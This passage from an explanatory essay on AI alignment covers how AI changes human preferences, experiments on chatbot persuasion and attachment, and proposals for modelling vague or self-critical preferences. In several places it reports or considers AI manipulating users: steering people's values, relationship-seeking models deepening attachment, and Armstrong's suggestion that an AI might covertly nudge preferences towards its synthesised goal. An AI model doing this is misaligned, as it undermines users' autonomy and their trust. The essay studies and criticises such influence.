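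Their formula for bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences with and without the AI, which can hide large changes. Suppose political views run from −10 to 10, and an AI is equally likely to turn a moderate at 0 into an extremist at either end. The average is still 0, so by this measure the AI has had no influence. Comparing the full distributions of possible preferences would fix this.

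An engineer couldn't build the system from Kanwal and Tran's paper, because it doesn't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much influence to allow or which baseline to use. If moving from novels to videos counts as 3 units, for example, an influence budget of 4 permits the nudge, while a budget of 2 forbids it. Kanwal and Tran say these choices are value judgements as well as technical ones, and that designers should state them explicitly, which would be useful.

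The proposal also keeps a hidden target. The AI is supposed to increase *R*\*, the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole course of events, which it can't observe and has to estimate. Kanwal and Tran no longer assume that preferences are fixed, but they still assume there is a correct score for how well someone's life goes.

### Experiments on AI influence

Carroll and colleagues assume that an AI can change what people want, and several recent experiments have tested this. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on dilemmas such as whether to move to another city for a better-paid job. 150 of them first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Everyone then rated their values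 on a six-point scale.

After talking with an AI, people gave more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones. This shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than among people who only read the text. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time for thought may explain part of the effect.

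A defender of the fixed-target view could say that the conversations only brought some values to mind for a few minutes, and Rahman and colleagues favour a similar explanation. But people often consult a chatbot just before making a decision, so even a brief shift could affect what they choose. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with AI changed people's opinions even when the researchers hadn't told the AI to persuade anyone.

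The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. They assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Immediately afterwards, each group leaned towards its chatbot's way of reasoning, and the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered particular conclusions. However, in a second experiment the shift also affected people's judgments of social and political policies.

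In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed short descriptions of wrongdoing with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings of immorality fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. The comparison scenarios started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

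AI can also change how much people want to talk to AI. In experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them a partner. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they became personal.

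Some of these people may have learned that the AI was kinder than they expected, which most of us would consider a good reason to change one's mind. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) argues that developers should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, and that they need to know what caused a change to decide whether to follow it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.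 Yet relationship-seeking AI made people more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, with no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

People wanted the AI more while enjoying it less, as some addicts do with a drug. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers usually train on overestimate people's long-run approval of this behaviour. A developer who chose between the versions after one session would pick the one whose appeal fades.

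In these experiments, the researchers decided how the AI would behave. They didn't train it on users' reactions to see whether it would learn to change the users' preferences. The results therefore support Carroll and colleagues' assumption that AI can influence people, but don't show how often ordinary training teaches an AI to do so.

Developers may also influence people on purpose while collecting ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to express preferences that fit the formula a training method assumes. It still treats those preferences as evidence of a "ground-truth" reward function.

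### A fixed rule about change

A defender of the fixed-target picture can accept that tastes change and look for the target in a person's preferences about how they should change. The woman with the novels might say, "Don't change my tastes without asking me." That preference would rule out the nudge, no matter how much she later came to like videos.

A proof by Carroll and colleagues partly supports this reply. They show that any standard for scoring whole histories turns a problem with changing preferences into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function. The designer makes the state a record of everything that has happened so far and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is the standard's score for the whole history. Anyone who has the right standard therefore has a fixed target, but the proof doesn't show how to find that standard.

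Becker and Murphy's approach to addiction suggests one answer, which is to treat a person's current preferences as another input to a single unchanging function. In its simplest form, this function scores each evening by the preferences the woman has that evening. That is the same as real-time reward, which favoured the nudge, so the function doesn't protect her from influence even though it stays fixed.

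Her own rule would protect her better, but the app could lead her to change it too. After a month she might say, "Stop asking and surprise me." Alice's request to refuse unhealthy food was likewise a rule about her own future preferences, and she later withdrew it. Alice's assistant can follow her first rule, follow her latest one, or act only when both allow it, so it now has to choose between her rules as well as her preferences. A further rule about when she may withdraw such rules could also change.

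Looking at higher-level preferences may still make the problem smaller. Both before and after she comes to prefer videos, the woman might object to the app lying to her. If every version of a person agrees on a rule, the AI has a fixed target at least on that point. Bob's case is harder because he may want nobody to deceive him both before and after his conversion, but afterwards he thinks the newspapers are the ones deceiving him. He applies the same rule using beliefs that the AI gave him, so someone else has to judge what is true.

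A law or a company policy could also fix the standard, so the AI couldn't change it by influencing the user. The AI would then have a stable target, but somebody else would have chosen it for the user. Carroll and colleagues would call this privileged reward.

How much the reply helps depends on whether people's rules about influence are more stable than their other preferences, and these experiments didn't measure that. Carroll and colleagues can't state such rules directly in their model, because its reward functions score what happens in the world, not changes from one θ to another. They suggest extending it to do so. They are cautiously optimistic even without a complete theory, because people often find mutually acceptable ways to help friends whose wants are changing.

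## Value learning for vague and self-critical preferences

A friend can also help someone who doesn't yet know what she wants. Suppose Helen is an architect with two young children, and her firm has offered her the job of overseeing construction of a new hospital. She would love the work, but she would miss most of her children's bedtimes for three years. Neither choice seems clearly better to her. She also distrusts her ambition, which she thinks comes from wanting to impress her father. An AI assistant keeps her diary, drafts her letters and could reply to the firm for her. Researchers have proposed at least four ways for the assistant to represent what Helen wants without assuming that she already has exact preferences. The scores in the examples below are invented.

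### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal values, proposes building a utility function from small comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions it needs.

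Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental model, such as "I'd rather be home at bedtime than not". These comparisons are part of how someone thinks, so his earlier proof, which covers only behaviour, doesn't apply to them. He accepts that treating them as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. Researchers would also have to work out which brain activity stands for "home" or "bedtime", and he suggests looking for internal variables that predict things in the outside world.

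The easiest way to bring out a partial preference is to ask, but a question can create a preference that wasn't there before. Armstrong therefore limits the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", which a person can answer without a long chain of reasoning. The assistant could ask Helen whether she would rather design a hospital or a row of shops, but it wouldn't be allowed to lead her through an hour of questions about her father.

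The AI then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Suppose the appeal of the hospital has a weight of 7 and being home at bedtime has a weight of 5, so accepting the job wins. Meta-preferences can raise or lower these weights. If Helen's wish to be less ambitious cuts the hospital's weight to 4, declining wins by 5 to 4. A part-time version of the job that kept 70 per cent of the appeal and 80 per cent of the bedtimes would beat both:

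0.7 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.8

Armstrong expects compromises like this to be common, because people's preferences rarely oppose each other completely.

If the firm won't offer a part-time job, the answer depends on how much Helen's wish counts. If her wish had cut the hospital's weight only to 6, she would accept. Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences win automatically, since a vague wish to live by some rule shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person. He hopes the many possible ways of doing the sums would all avoid disasters. They might, because any of them would include people's strong preference to stay alive. But they could still give Helen different answers. He leaves open what to do with meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to stop questioning one's own wishes.

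Armstrong agrees that human preferences are far from a utility function. He still wants to end with one because he thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself. He expects human preferences to stabilise soon anyway, and would rather construct a stable version carefully than leave the outcome to drift. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another. He writes of "synthesising" the function rather than learning it, so his approach keeps the precision of a utility function without claiming that the function already existed. One reader of his research agenda agreed that some formal synthesis was needed but doubted that it should produce a utility function.

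In another, more worrying exchange with a reader, Armstrong suggested that if the finished function was safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it, since people tend to reject a machine's account of what they truly want. The reader asked why people shouldn't be free to change the function instead, and pointed out that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Letting people change the function suits Helen better, because her objections to a summary of her values are evidence about those values.

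Short, one-step questions reduce the risk that people's answers will depend on question order. But people often need more than one step to criticise themselves. Helen thought for some time before she connected her ambition with her father. One-step questions would probably miss that connection, and longer ones might suggest it to her.

### Leaving some options unranked

A second approach is to let the assistant have no ranking where Helen has none. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang gave an influential argument that such cases exist, discussing hard comparisons such as a career in accounting against one in skydiving. Suppose Helen thinks neither the hospital job nor her present job is better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year would make the hospital job better. She doesn't think it would, so the jobs aren't equal either.

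Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. According to Chang, some hold that either one job is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others think the jobs can't be compared, or that the word "better" is too vague to give an answer. Chang argues that the jobs can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

She uses what she calls a chaining argument to show that the two jobs are comparable at all. She starts with an imaginary hospital job so dull and badly paid that Helen's present job is plainly better, then improves it in small steps, one respect at a time, until it matches the real offer. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the real offer must be comparable with Helen's present job. The weak point is the assumption about small steps, since similar reasoning would show that a man never goes bald by losing one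 hair at a time. Some philosophers also doubt that parity would help Helen, because she would face much the same difficulty if the jobs were incomparable.

A programmer can represent either view by having the assistant keep two scores for each option, one for work and one for family. A single score would not be enough, because if the hospital and the present job had the same score, any bonus would break the tie. Suppose the hospital scores (8, 3), the hospital with £500 more scores (8.1, 3), and the present job scores (4, 8). If the assistant prefers an option only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, it prefers the hospital with the bonus to the hospital without it, but has no preference between either of these and the present job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists several representations of this kind and cites two experimental papers as evidence that people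 have incomplete preferences.

An obvious objection is that a system that has to act will behave as if it ranked the options. If the firm wants an answer by Friday and treats silence as a refusal, the assistant can't avoid choosing. But a single choice doesn't prove that it has a ranking. The £500 bonus provides a test, because an assistant that treated the jobs as equal would switch for the bonus, while one with a real gap in its ranking wouldn't. Still, if the assistant always lets deadlines pass when it has no preference, Helen will stay in her present job as though it were better, so the gap is harmless only if the assistant hands her the decision in time.

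Chang recommends this for AI in general, with people making the hard choices. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she links AI misalignment to the assumption that there are only three ways to compare values. She also thinks a person can gain a reason to pursue a career by committing to it through an act of will. If Chang is right, an assistant that waits to discover which job Helen prefers may be waiting for something Helen has yet to decide.

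Gaps in an AI's preferences might also make it safer. Suppose the assistant earns 9 points for a day of arranging site visits and 6 for a day of family errands. It would score more if Helen took the hospital job, so it has a reason to nudge her towards taking it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes giving an assistant complete preferences within each activity but none between different mixes of activities. The assistant would then plan site visits well without preferring more or fewer of them. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

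### Keeping several models of one person

An assistant could also keep several models of Helen, each with a complete ranking, and act cautiously where they disagree. Formally, this can look like an incomplete preference with a gap wherever the models conflict, but the disagreement may reflect only what the assistant doesn't know about her. Steiner's Relative Goodhart supports caution even if none of the models is the true one.

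| | Score if career comes first | Score if family comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the job | 9 | 2 |
| Decline it | 2 | 9 |
| Ask for a six-month trial | 6 | 6 |

If the assistant gives both models equal weight, the trial has the highest average, 6, against 5.5 for either alternative. The trial also has the best worst case. If the assistant becomes 80 per cent confident in the career model, accepting averages 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, but the trial is still the choice under a worst-case rule. Compared with accepting, the trial leaves Helen 3 points worse off if the career model is right and 4 points better off if the family model is right. That gain may matter more than the loss, because she can look for another big project later but can't get back the bedtimes she misses.

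Caution does more harm if Helen's vagueness never resolves. Suppose the firm will hold the job open, but she loses half a point to worry and lost goodwill for each month of delay. If two months of questions would show which model is right, she ends up with 9 − 1 = 8, which is better than starting the trial today. If there is no fact about her that would make either model right, the questions are useless, and after a year she has lost 6 points, the whole value of the trial. The assistant may not be able to tell which situation it is in. It could limit the harm by setting a deadline for its questions, or by being cautious only about steps that are hard to undo.

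Someone also has to choose which models to include. Under a worst-case rule, any single model can rule out an option, so a far-fetched one in which Helen secretly hates hospitals could also block the trial. Excluding it requires a judgement about which models are reasonable, and that judgement can't be inferred from her behaviour.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, proposes changing what the assistant aims at. It divides the preference-based approach to alignment into four assumptions.

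| Assumption | Main objections | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they maximise a utility function | They make systematic errors, leave some options unranked and build their preferences from reasons | Model how people evaluate options and weigh their values with limited time |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility | Rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and the theory doesn't cover which preferences are acceptable | Build systems that are consistent within a task, and that can reason about norms |
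| An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change, and differ between contexts | Align it with the ideal of a good assistant |
| An AI is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | Adding up ratings can override the people most at risk, and nobody could compute or enforce the result for all humanity | Give different systems different standards, agreed by the people they affect |

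Their objection to the second assumption draws on Thornley's reply to the money-pump argument. For the first, they suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Helen would first judge the job interesting, useful to patients and hard on her children. She would then weigh these judgements against each other, leaving a gap where she couldn't compare them, and finally decide.

They also suggest getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof by assuming that people use their limited time and attention fairly sensibly. This assumption would rule out a Helen who always does the opposite of what she wants, and would give more weight to choices she made after long thought. It is still normative, but milder than assuming perfect rationality.

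The case for combining everyone's preferences rests partly on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

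If Helen's preferences have gaps, she has no *U* to put into the sum, and the theorem doesn't apply.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what someone wants. It recognises hard choices and helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It respects the values behind people's requests, lets those values grow without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. Helen's assistant might find out how many evenings the last project director spent on site, but it wouldn't decide for her. If she asked it to hide the offer from her husband, it might try to dissuade her. It still has to learn her preferences, but it treats them only as information about how to help.

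Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so they apply a standard for good answers rather than report what they want for themselves.

The assistant can leave the job offer to Helen, but it makes hundreds of smaller choices, such as whether to book a meeting at six in the evening. Over a year, these choices amount to a policy on how often she is home at bedtime. The paper accepts ordinary reward functions for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Helen could likewise allow one evening meeting a week without deciding how much her family matters compared with her career.

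Moving the target from Helen's wants to the assistant's role doesn't remove the vagueness, because a standard such as "respect her autonomy" is also vague, and people may disagree about it. But they can argue about such a standard in public more easily than about Helen's wants, as people have long done with the duties of doctors and lawyers.

Here is how far each approach meets the three objections.

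| Approach | Vagueness may never resolve | Answers may depend on the order of questions | A system that must choose acts as if it had a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up partial preferences | Answered, because the sum always gives a result | Partly, by asking short questions | Accepted, since the aim is to build a ranking |
| Incomplete preferences | Answered, because "no ranking" is a possible result | Partly, if answers that change with the order count as gaps | Answered only if a person decides in time |
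| Several models | Only with a time limit, or if caution is for steps that are hard to undo | Partly, by keeping a model for each order | Partly, if some option is acceptable to every model |
| Role standards | Mostly, because the assistant informs and the person decides | Only if the standard covers how to ask | For large choices; small ones need agreed rules |

### Asking for reasons instead of ratings

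All four approaches need richer information about people than a score out of 100, and several trials have tried to collect it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited a group of 500 Americans whose mix of age, sex and politics matched the population's. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks for advice about having an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

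GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. It asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to, then summarised their answers on a "values card". The card was meant to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. One woman began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. When GPT-4 asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant at college. She said she would have had an abortion then, but that her faith had since matured. Her card was about helping people keep to their religious beliefs. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants produced a card.

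Participants then read three stories, also by GPT-4, about people who switched from choosing by one value to choosing by another. They said whether each person had become wiser, in the sense that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new, producing what they called a moral graph. For Helen, "be there at bedtime" and "do work that matters" might both lead to "be someone my children can count on", which allows her to miss a bedtime if she has warned them.

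The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. The arrows directly link fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, and most pairs have no ranking. To get guidance from the graph, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. It scores every value based on the arrows that lead to it, which turns the incomplete graph into a ranking in any given context.

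PageRank's ranking did seem to reflect experience. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the value they mentioned most often was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people's arrows were added, while it fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. A second figure, also 89 per cent, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main results, it is the share of people who thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second is a much stronger claim, since people can think their value was placed fairly without preferring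 the winner.

The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't report whether people would have approved of an equally good story about the opposite change. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could write stories in both directions for each pair and keep an arrow only if people favor its direction over the reverse.

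A gentle manner isn't much protection against influence either. Teng and colleagues found that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings for at least two weeks, even though their instructions told the chatbot to be respectful and neutral, avoid taking sides and end each round with a question.

The moral graph also got higher ratings than pol.is, an existing website where people vote on one another's short statements, on every question about legitimacy that the researchers compared. The pol.is ratings came from two further groups of 300 people. Some of the difference may come from the several minutes of an interviewer's attention that the moral graph's participants received. The researchers didn't train a model on the graph, so they couldn't test whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

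A smaller study measured whether reflection helps an AI predict people's judgements. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people whether a blue figure gathering apples among other figures' orchards was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features they were using, suggested others and asked for their reactions. The participants then labelled 50 scenes. Given the whole conversation, the model classified scenes with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version given examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue reached 59 per cent.

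In a second experiment, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed either way. Reflection raised accuracy from 53 to 65 per cent, but a simple network trained on 30 plain labels from each person reached 79 per cent. The reflective method was given only six examples per person, so it may be most useful when examples are scarce. It did better than the networks in the apple experiment, where people disagreed more about what counted as respectful.

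The participants labelled the scenes after the conversation, and several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The model may therefore have predicted their labels better partly because they had adopted its categories. Labels collected before the conversation, or a few weeks after it, would help show how much this mattered. Neither this study nor the moral graph study tested whether the order of the questions affected the answers. Helen might describe herself differently if the interviewer asked about her children before her father.

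Other researchers have tried different checks. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated unlabelled AI answers to five scenarios by how much each answer sounded like them. When the AI's picture of a participant's values differed from the participant's own, the researchers asked whether the difference revealed a blind spot in the participant or a fault in the AI. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a method in which people play role-playing games about privacy and a language model writes a moral profile of each player. The profile passes if it predicts the player's decisions in new scenarios. That standard is clear, but a profile could correctly predict that Helen will take the hospital job and still omit that she wishes she wanted it less.

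### How developers' documents describe values

AI companies also write down how their models should behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares possible answers using a short list of written principles, and developers train on those comparisons. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. *Full-Stack Alignment*, dated December 2025, classes both as "values-as-text", meaning that they express values in ordinary language without committing to what a value is or how values fit together. On that reading, the documents neither adopt nor reject the fixed-target picture.

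The same paper gives the example of a model that must "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful could mean supplying the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 2023 project in which Anthropic asked the public for principles and "The AI should be fun" won broad support.

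*Full-Stack Alignment* would replace loose text with "thick" models of value, which record why someone holds a value and how it relates to others. A model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. It could also count a change of values as an improvement if the new value corrected an error or omission in the old one. The paper describes these models as still mostly theoretical. Its co-authors include all three researchers behind the moral graph, so they are comparing the developers' documents with a rival of their own. They also give little credit to an advantage of loose text, which lets a model try to be helpful to Helen without anyone claiming to know her utility function.

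*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which shares two authors with that paper, is more favourable to the developers. It counts Constitutional AI as a step towards training models on principles of good assistance instead of on preferences. The two judgements are compatible, since a document can set a standard for a role without defining it precisely. Developers also revise these documents, so a criticism from 2025 may not apply to later versions.

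Agreement by the people affected is the part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that has made the least progress. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues described teams inside large companies setting the targets and a small group of paid contractors supplying the comparisons. Anthropic tried to involve more people through its project with the public, but the vague principles it produced suggest that collecting more opinions isn't enough. People would also need a way to work out what an assistant should do in a case like Helen's, where a user wants two things, disapproves of wanting one of them and has to answer by Friday.
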